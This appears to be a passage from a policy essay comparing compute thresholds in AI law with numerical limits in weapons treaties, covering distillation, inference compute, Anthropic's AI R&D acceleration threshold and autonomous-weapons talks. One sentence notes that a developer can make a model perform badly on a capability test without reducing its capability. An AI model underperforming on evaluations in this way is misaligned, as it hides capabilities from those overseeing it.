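The first proposed amendment, covering every student of a large teacher, resembles the provision that New York enacted in 2025 and removed in March 2026. The second, dividing the threshold by ten, would cover too much, because distillation doesn't always reduce compute by a factor of ten. In the experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, so the lower threshold would bring in many students much weaker than the models the law was meant to cover. The EU can already deal with individual cases, because Article 51 lets officials classify a model by benchmarks and other technical tools, as Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

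The EU partly solves the problem of developers expanding a smaller model into a larger one, because the word "cumulative" in its rules probably means that officials add the compute used to train the smaller model to that of the later run. No law adjusts for the compute that expansion saves. The saving depends on the exact method, so a regulator would have to choose between a correction too large for most developers and one too small for the best.

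None of the thresholds counts the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gain continues further in mathematics and programming. Under their amendment, a model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the usual computation per answer would count as a model trained with 10^26 operations.

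Users often choose how long a model should work on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold for a company that pays for long answers and below it for a student who wants short ones. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt how attractive the technique is as a way to avoid regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

### Progress without any intent to avoid

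Even if no developer tried to avoid a threshold, better training methods would slowly change which models it covers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the trend continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations that month by using about 4 × 10^23 operations in December 2026. The confidence interval gives a range of 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24, which is too wide for a regulator to build into a formula.

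The average may also be misleading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations and found that small models had gained much less than that estimate suggests. Most of the improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, better algorithms help developers with very large computers more than those with small ones, which would favor a rule based on detecting large computers.

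A model below the threshold can be better than one above it. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI's original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 and does better than GPT-4 on standard tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from earlier that year, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

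Distillation produces larger gaps. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One started from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, and after the extra training it beat OpenAI's o1-mini on two mathematics tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the original. That is far too little to affect whether the model crosses a threshold or to make anyone the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third rule.

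Computation at the time of use matters more than it did when governments set the thresholds. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in an American mathematics competition for school students with one attempt at each. It solved 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them, with no further training of o1 itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists such gains as something current thresholds do not capture.

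Developers are also using more of their computers to run AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that the same hardware can now run nearly twice as many agents as it could a year earlier.

### More models above the figures

Some capable models stay below the thresholds, but the number above them is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning made the most detailed forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). When they wrote in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were estimated to be above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. They assumed that the world's compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different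 sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

| End of year | Models above 10^25, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 to within its 90% intervals, but this is a weaker test than predicting new data, because Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data that included those years. The forecast covers models worldwide, including some that their developers will never offer in Europe or California. But it leaves out modified versions, and it misses obscure models because it starts from a database of notable ones.

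Training has also become cheaper. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would reduce those costs to about $3 million and $30 million by the end of 2026. A developer has more reason to avoid duties that cost a few million dollars when its model costs $3 million than when it costs $70 million, so the incentive to stay below a fixed threshold grows over time.

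Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators must either cope with many more models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exclude even more of the capable models that better methods produce with less compute.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a filter

A dispute over these trends began in 2024. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that would have to comply with such rules if its models grew large enough, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her argument into advice for policymakers. Her argument doesn't depend on the company's interests, though, and much of it concerns measurement.

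Hooker thinks a fixed number works when what it measures has a stable distribution. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, because babies born in ten years will weigh much the same as babies born now. But the relation between compute and performance changes every year. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years, and Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion.

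That comparison exaggerates the change because it counts parameters rather than compute. Llama-3 has 4% of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Using about a fifth of the compute is still a striking result, but the reduction is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

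She also objects that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do at 10^26 operations. Researchers can predict fairly well how training compute reduces a model's error on text, but not when a particular skill will appear, and they often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. A compute threshold also does not account for safety training, so two models trained with the same amount of compute are considered equally risky even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

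Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They describe a chain in which compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. Imperfect correlations weaken along such a chain. For example, if each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds, though crude, are good enough for an initial filter and better at it than the alternatives. For instance, a developer can make a model perform badly on a known capability test without making it any less capable. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones.

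The two sides disagree less about how good the proxy is than about what a government should do with a poor one. Hooker worries that dangerous models will escape attention and that officials will spend their time on the wrong ones. Heim and Koessler accept some of both problems in exchange for a test that a developer can apply before training.

Evidence since then has weakened parts of both arguments. Hooker complained that the American threshold covered no model in use and might become "decorative". By April 2025 two public models had probably passed it, and about two dozen have now if the forecast above is right. She also complained that governments had not specified how to count operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines specified much of this, but the American laws still contain very little detail on it.

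Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning typically took around 1% as much compute. But when xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A regulator that followed the recommendation would have missed about half of that model's training compute. The results of o1 and the distilled models also look like leapfrogging, at least in mathematics.

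They still have the better case on their central point, however, because the most capable models continue to come from developers that use enormous amounts of compute, even if a given model uses less than its predecessor. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 is therefore a reasonable way to find the leading developers, though it does poorly, and worse each year, at finding every model that could do a particular kind of harm.

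### Changing the figure

Regulators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it still covers models of the same ability. The EU might now need a threshold near 4 × 10^23 FLOP to cover models as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model from December 2023. The Commission would then have to supervise a large part of the industry, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP two years ago. Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold may not need to fall that fast, because society can adapt. If hospitals and power companies use AI to repair their software, for instance, a model that could once have broken into it becomes less dangerous.

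Alternatively, the threshold could be set relative to the largest model. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload a small agency could plan for. It would also suit the EU's law, which already judges models against the most advanced ones.

But a rule of this kind depends on how a model compares with the largest one, not on how dangerous it is. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and new models between the old and new thresholds become exempt although they are as dangerous as before. Developers would also need to know how much compute a rival used, which the rival may keep secret. The rule would make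 no sense as a treaty cap, because anyone who broke the cap would raise it for everyone else.

Hooker's version would cover the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. She compares it to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with wages. The number of models covered would depend heavily on which models officials count. Hugging Face listed more than a million models in late 2024, and 5% of those would be more than 50,000. Epoch AI's list of notable models has about 450 entries, and 5% of those would be about 22. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would be covered, which removes one of the main advantages of a fixed numerical threshold.

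### Adding conditions

A legislature can keep a compute threshold and add a test of what the model can do. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California bill that was later vetoed, also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have covered models that reached that performance with less compute through better algorithms or distillation. But coverage would then have depended on expected performance, which is easier to dispute than a calculation of compute. The legislature dropped the wording before the final vote.

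Adding a condition to a threshold can also give developers another way to avoid it. The American order's lower threshold for biological models applied only to those trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Hooker noted that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Meta's Galactica, trained on scientific papers, could already work with biological sequences without being primarily a biological model. The word "primarily" had the same effect as the second figure in the 2022 chip rule, because a developer could avoid either rule by failing to meet just one of its conditions.

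Conditions work better as alternatives, so that meeting any one of them is enough for a model to be covered. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users, for example, which would cover a widely used model even if its training compute is modest. The drawback is that the rule will cover more models that are harmless, which is tolerable when the developer only has to file a report.

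### Regulating the developer

Most of the gaps described in this section arise because a threshold applies to one model at a time. A law could instead apply to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes selecting developers by something like their total yearly spending on AI research and regulating how they manage risk across everything they build.

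A developer covered in this way would gain nothing by shrinking a training run, or by selling a distilled model while hiding the larger model it was trained from. Officials would not have to decide whether a monthly update created a new model, or how to convert the compute used to run a model into training compute. Money is also easier to audit than computing operations, since companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors.

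California, New York and Illinois apply a revenue test, but only to companies that already meet the compute condition. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore outside all three laws. The states could remove the compute condition for large companies and keep it for everyone else, which would exempt only developers with both low revenue and below-threshold compute.

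Regulating the developer also leaves gaps. DeepSeek was a small company by revenue when it released V3, and a start-up that distils a published model may spend very little. A large company could try to move its riskiest work to a separate firm, which is why the state laws count the revenue of affiliates. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can modify the model, including people no revenue test would cover.

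The approach is even less useful for a treaty, because a government laboratory has no revenue and its budget may be secret. A cap has to apply to the training run itself, so better training methods directly weaken it. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, then after about 27 months MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations would permit a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 at the start. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would have to find out what a few researchers were working on, and such research can begin with small experiments that don't need a large data centre or much electricity.

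## Numbers for weapons and capability descriptions for AI

Weapons law used numerical limits long before anyone counted training compute. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of mostly European governments renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, roughly the dividing line between a rifle bullet and the lightest artillery shell of the time. Anyone with a pair of scales could apply the rule, but it didn't last. Within fifty years armies were firing small explosive shells at aircraft, and the shells of today's 20-millimetre cannon weigh about 100 grams. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law describes the surviving rule as a ban on shooting people with bullets that explode inside the human body. This version replaces the weight limit with a description, which the United States also disputes.

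Governments could therefore have chosen numbers for autonomous weapons and descriptions for AI models, and in some places lawmakers and companies have done so.

### Grams, days and failure rates in the mine and cluster munition treaties

The CCW's protocol on mines, amended in 1996, relies heavily on figures. A mine is about the simplest autonomous weapon, since it explodes when something sets it off, with no soldier present. Some plastic mines contained so little metal that clearance teams could hardly find them, so the protocol requires anti-personnel mines to give a detector a signal equivalent to that from "8 grammes or more of iron in a single coherent mass". An engineer can test this by burying a mine and an eight-gram piece of iron at the same depth and comparing the signals. This leaves a little room for argument, because detectors differ and the protocol specifies only "commonly-available"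 equipment.

Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must also disarm themselves. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with a back-up feature, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Testing a failure rate takes more effort than testing a weight. If the true failure rate were 10%, 29 mines in a row would all self-destruct only about 5% of the time (0.9^29), so a manufacturer that tests 29 without a failure can be fairly confident of meeting the first limit. To be as confident of meeting the second, it would need to test 2,995 mines without a failure. Testing the back-up separately would require far fewer. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a back-up that fails 1% of the time meets the limit (10% × 1% = 0.1%), and 299 tests without a failure would support that figure.

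The protocol allows mines that throw their fragments in one direction to remain outside a fenced and marked area for at most 72 hours, provided that the unit that placed them stays close by and watches the area to keep civilians out.

No inspectors enforce these rules. States report on their own compliance, and those that couldn't meet the technical requirements at once could defer them for up to nine years. But clearance teams dig up mines for decades after they are laid, and a mine with too little metal in it is evidence against its maker.

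The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW in 2008, uses numbers to define an exception. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon is exempt if it contains "fewer than ten explosive submunitions", each of them weighs more than four kilograms and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features, and each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object". The Swedish and French BONUS artillery shell is exempt. It releases two submunitions of about 6.5 kilograms, which scan the ground for vehicles as they fall. The American CBU-97 bomb isn't exempt, because it releases 40 smaller warheads with sensors. An inspector can check the count and weight by taking one shell apart, and the result applies to every shell of that design.

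The condition about detecting a target is odd beside the GGE's text. The drafters of 2008 counted a submunition's ability to find its own target in its favour, because they considered such a weapon safer than one that explodes wherever it lands. Under paragraph 25, the same ability brings the weapon into the regulated category unless the gunners themselves determined which particular vehicles to attack.

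Some governments had wanted to exempt submunitions with a low failure rate instead. Their model was Israel's M85, which self-destructs if it fails to explode on impact, because only about 1% had failed in tests. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), written for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, found a failure rate in the field several times higher. This work helped persuade states to define the exception by what a munition contains. The number of submunitions in a shell is the same in battle as in tests, though their failure rate may be very different.

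A clear figure, such as a date of manufacture, doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2011 the parties to the CCW tried to conclude a weaker protocol, whose main ban would have covered cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments objected because banning the older munitions would have given approval to the newer ones, and the talks failed.

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines sets no limits in grams or days. It covers mines that explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC used almost the same words in its proposed ban on LAWS that people can trigger. These treaties mostly use numbers to regulate weapons that armies keep or to define exceptions, while a short description was enough where states gave up a whole class of weapon.

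### Limits that an autonomous weapon could carry

The GGE's mandate required it to take the CCW's existing protocols into account as examples, according to the agenda in the United Nations transcript. Its drafts adopted the kinds of limit found in the mine protocol but not the numbers. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have had states restrict the types of target and the "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", and keep LAWS within "a defined perimeter". The draft that delegates brought to their last week of talks contained much the same restrictions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

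On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had brought one of the measures on human control "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), that report said states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. On this point, the text the group adopted the next day therefore seems close to its position three years earlier.

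The ICRC wants more limits than the states do, but it hasn't proposed figures. ICRC (2026), a position paper on autonomous weapons, calls for limits on duration, scale and area, and would allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked states to keep the detail of the draft's measures and to restore a limit to "military objectives by nature", which it traced to earlier drafts. But the December draft says only "military objects", a looser phrase that a government could read to include a civilian bus carrying soldiers.

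Probably the best argument for a limit in hours is that the area where a moving target could be grows with the square of the time since it was seen. Suppose an officer sees an enemy lorry that can travel at 50 km/h and sends a drone to find it. After one minute, the lorry is somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 0.8 kilometres and an area of about 2 square kilometres. After two hours, the radius is 100 kilometres and the area is about 31,000 square kilometres. Halving the time allowed for the search cuts the area the officer needs to know something about to a quarter. This example puts Brazil's worry about delay into numbers.

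Other figures are just as easy to invent. The ones below are illustrations, and no state has proposed them.

| Limit | Possible figure | What an outsider could check | Likely military objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | two hours of searching | fuel or battery gives an upper bound; the software setting needs access | an enemy who knows the limit can wait it out |
| Area | 10 km by 10 km | impact sites reveal gross breaches | targets drive out of the box |
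| Engagements | one per launch | the number of warheads | a ship's gun has to fire until the attack ends |
| Target types | tanks, warships and military radars | what the weapon hit | enemies also move troops in ordinary vehicles |
| Wrong targets | one in 1,000 objects examined | repeated trials with the real software | trials reveal how to fool the weapon |

Only the number of warheads is as easy to check as the number of submunitions in a shell. The rest depend on software settings or on what happened in a particular attack, so checking them would require the records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

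A case from Ukraine shows that a weapon can stay within limits on time and area and still kill civilians. According to Asia Times, which relies on a New York Times report, a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where an AI system chose the precise target, probably the propane tanks. The drone made one engagement, and its software presumably chose among targets only briefly and within a very small area, so it would have satisfied any plausible limit on hours, square kilometres or engagements. Of the restrictions in the table, it would have broken only the one on target types, which is written in words rather than numbers.

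Numerical limits also need a defined unit. If 50 drones share one targeting computer and each may attack once, they could be counted as 50 systems with one engagement each or as one system with 50. Paragraph 25 defines the weapon as whatever operates together, and Sari argued at EJIL: Talk! that the combination may change with circumstances. A state could stay within a limit of ten engagements by describing the network as 50 separate weapons. Drafters could prevent this by counting per attack, but they would then have to define an attack.

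### Reliability as a percentage

Reliability seems the most natural requirement to express as a number, since the mine protocol already does so. During the September talks, the United Arab Emirates asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text required, according to the United Nations transcript. France, Australia and Singapore responded by asking to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before those words. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use all of them.

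A legal drafter could replace "adequately reliable" with a rate, such as mistaking no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank. By the same arithmetic as for mines, 2,995 correct results in a row would demonstrate this with 95% confidence. But the harm from a given error rate depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose the drone recognises 90% of tanks and encounters 200 civilian lorries for every tank. On average it makes 0.2 false identifications for every 0.9 correct ones, so about 18% of its attacks hit lorries. On a busier road with 2,000 lorries for every tank, the share rises to 69%, even though the software and its error rate are the same.

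A mine's self-destruct timer also works much the same wherever the mine is laid, apart from the effects of heat and cold, but recognition software may fail in fog or against a new kind of camouflage. Ukraine told the group that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough.

A rate would be useful as a minimum standard for approving a weapon, but misleading as a guide to whether a commander may use it on a given day. The M85 is a reason for caution even about using a rate for approval.

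### What armed forces object to

The strongest objection to fixed limits is that they suit some weapons but make others ineffective. A gun that stopped after ten engagements would leave its ship undefended against the eleventh missile, and an underwater vehicle may be out of radio contact for days. Ukraine, which has more recent experience with such weapons than almost any other state, argued that human judgement and control "can vary depending on the circumstances". Turkey said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the text did not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Russia likewise wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

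The objection is weaker against separate figures for separate weapons. The mine protocol, for example, sets limits of 30 and 120 days for scattered mines and 72 hours for directional ones. A LAWS protocol could likewise exempt defensive guns on ships and set a limit in hours for loitering munitions.

A treaty could also require numerical limits without fixing their values. The Pentagon's directive already expects autonomous weapons to finish within the time and area that the commander intended, so somebody has to choose both. A treaty could oblige commanders to enter these limits before launch, have the software enforce them and keep the record. The enemy wouldn't know the limits in advance. After a suspicious attack, an investigator with access to the record could compare the limits with what happened and see who set them. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation defended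 the words "human control" because someone has to establish who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. A limit chosen by a named officer would help establish that more than the words would.

A weakness is that a commander could always enter 48 hours and the whole province. Investigators would again have to judge whether that choice was reasonable.

The latest wording changes have not made the human role easier to measure. The December draft had required "human judgement and control". By September the chair and Turkey were both referring to control and human judgement, so it was no longer clear that "human" described the control. The chair also replaced "substantially", which he found unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material". As Britain had pointed out, lawyers who review weapons know "material" better, but it is no more precise.

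Timing may partly explain this. France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In the mine protocol, the figures for detectability and self-destruction are in a technical annex, and drafters usually write such annexes once they know what the treaty will regulate. The GGE could still add one to the instrument it will draft in 2027 and 2028.

### The training compute of a target-recognition model

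UNODA (2026) lists a side event at the September session that compared the AI laws of the EU and South Korea for ways to put human judgement and control into practice. But a rough calculation shows that training compute, the best-known figure in AI law, is useless for this purpose.

YOLOv8s, which the company Ultralytics released in 2023, is a small public model that finds objects in images. It can run on the kind of cheap processor that a drone carries. Ultralytics gives its cost as 28.6 billion operations per image. The formula for language models doesn't work here, because this type of model uses each parameter many times on one image, so it is easier to count by the image. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as analysing it. With the standard set of about 118,000 images and 500 passes through the set, the total is

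3 × 28.6 × 10^9 × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 5 × 10^18 operations

A computation of about 5 × 10^18 floating-point operations is a two-millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A single H100 at 35% utilisation could complete it in four hours. It is also a two-thousandth of 10^22, the level at which even MIRI's draft treaty would begin to require approval.

A weapons maker wouldn't need to repeat that work. It could train the finished model further with, say, 100 passes over 5,000 pictures of tanks. This adds about 4 × 10^16 operations, which an ordinary gaming computer could perform overnight. A threshold low enough to cover this training would also cover university coursework, wildlife cameras and a large part of the software industry.

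Even a perfect measurement of training compute wouldn't settle the delegates' argument, because compute is unrelated to whether a weapon chooses its own target. Training takes the same number of operations whether the drone will follow a tank that its pilot chose or pick one for itself. The ship's gun and the Harpy need no trained model. If a manufacturer put a model trained with 10^25 operations into a missile that a pilot locks on to one target, the missile would still fall outside paragraph 25.

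Compute works as a filter for general-purpose models because it roughly tracks what worries legislators about them. For a weapon, the closest equivalents are the limits a commander sets on how many hours it can operate and how many square kilometres it can cover.

### A company's threshold for AI-accelerated research

People who write AI rules have the same trouble as the GGE when they try to describe an ability directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with thresholds for what its models can do. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can make them safe.

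The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the ability as causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". A footnote defined "dramatic" numerically. Effective scaling means growth in training compute after adjusting for better algorithms, and Anthropic estimated that it had averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The acceleration would count as dramatic if two years of growth at that rate took place, or seemed likely to take place, within one year. That is a factor of 35², which the company rounded to 1,000.

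The figure is less exact than it looks because it depends on an adjustment that nobody can make precisely. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress halves the necessary compute every 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Someone then has to decide how much of the gain came from AI and how much from people or money.

By November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, had examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

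The policy's threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended filing of 10 November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR and the company therefore agreed that research was speeding up but emphasised different evidence for it. METR's doubling resembles the "two years in one" of the 2025 policy but is a different quantity. METR compared performance on tasks with a baseline from 2024 and 2025, while the policy's formula compared effective compute with an earlier and longer period. There is no agreed formula for converting one into the other. When American and Soviet seismologists disagreed about a yield, they were at least discussing the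 same physical quantity.

Including expected acceleration helps because a threshold that requires proof may apply too late. California's law covers intended training runs for the same reason. But outsiders can't contradict an expectation just by producing other data, as they could with an observation. They would have to show that the company never held the expectation or had no good grounds for it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors accelerate, so outside readers can't repeat METR's calculation.

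The securities filing provides a check that a company's own policy lacks, because American law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements in the document it uses to sell shares. This check works best against a company that exaggerates or hides something investors care about. Investors may welcome news of fast progress, so the company may have had less reason to conceal that it had crossed the line than a developer has under a compute threshold. That could easily change if crossing the line obliged the company to stop.

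### "Precursor" traits in a proposed ban

Legislators have also proposed rules based on capability descriptions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait, so that officials could act before a superintelligence exists.

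*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would cover existing products. Reason opposes most regulation of this kind, but Czechia and Israel made the same complaint about autonomous weapons: a description broad enough to cover the future danger also covers something useful that people already own. Drafters at the CCW responded with an exemption for chosen targets and argued about its wording for months. Drafters of a ban on AI traits would probably have to do the same, and developers could design systems to fit each exemption, as Nvidia designed chips around the 2022 chip rule.

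A compute cap like the one MIRI proposes avoids this argument, although it misclassifies some models. Errors in testing for precursor traits would depend on the tester. Two laboratories that give the same model different tools, instructions and amounts of time can disagree about whether it has a trait. A developer also can't be certain before training whether its model will have a forbidden trait, so it might break the law by accident.

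In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. METR's findings suggest that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree rather than a distinct event. A model helps build the next one if it writes code for the training run, or if it suggests an experiment to a researcher. An official would have to decide how much of the work humans must keep doing, which is nearly the same question as what counts as human intervention in a weapon.

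### Fully autonomous weapons in a supplier's contract

A contract dispute in February 2026 involved both weapons and AI. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense under terms that excluded its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic then went to court.

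In a statement during the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He didn't oppose them in principle but argued that current models were not reliable enough. His description uses the word "fully", which the GGE's drafts had dropped. Because the definition requires humans to be out of the loop entirely, the exclusion does not cover a targeting system whose operator approves every strike by reflex.

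The department's preferred test, lawful use, is no more definite. American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviews and "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The department makes these assessments itself, so a supplier that accepts the test is relying on its customer's judgment.

OpenAI reached a separate agreement with the department at about the same time and published part of the wording. The published clause bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the directive's central requirement is human judgment, so a department lawyer could argue that no policy requires "human control" and that the clause therefore forbids nothing.
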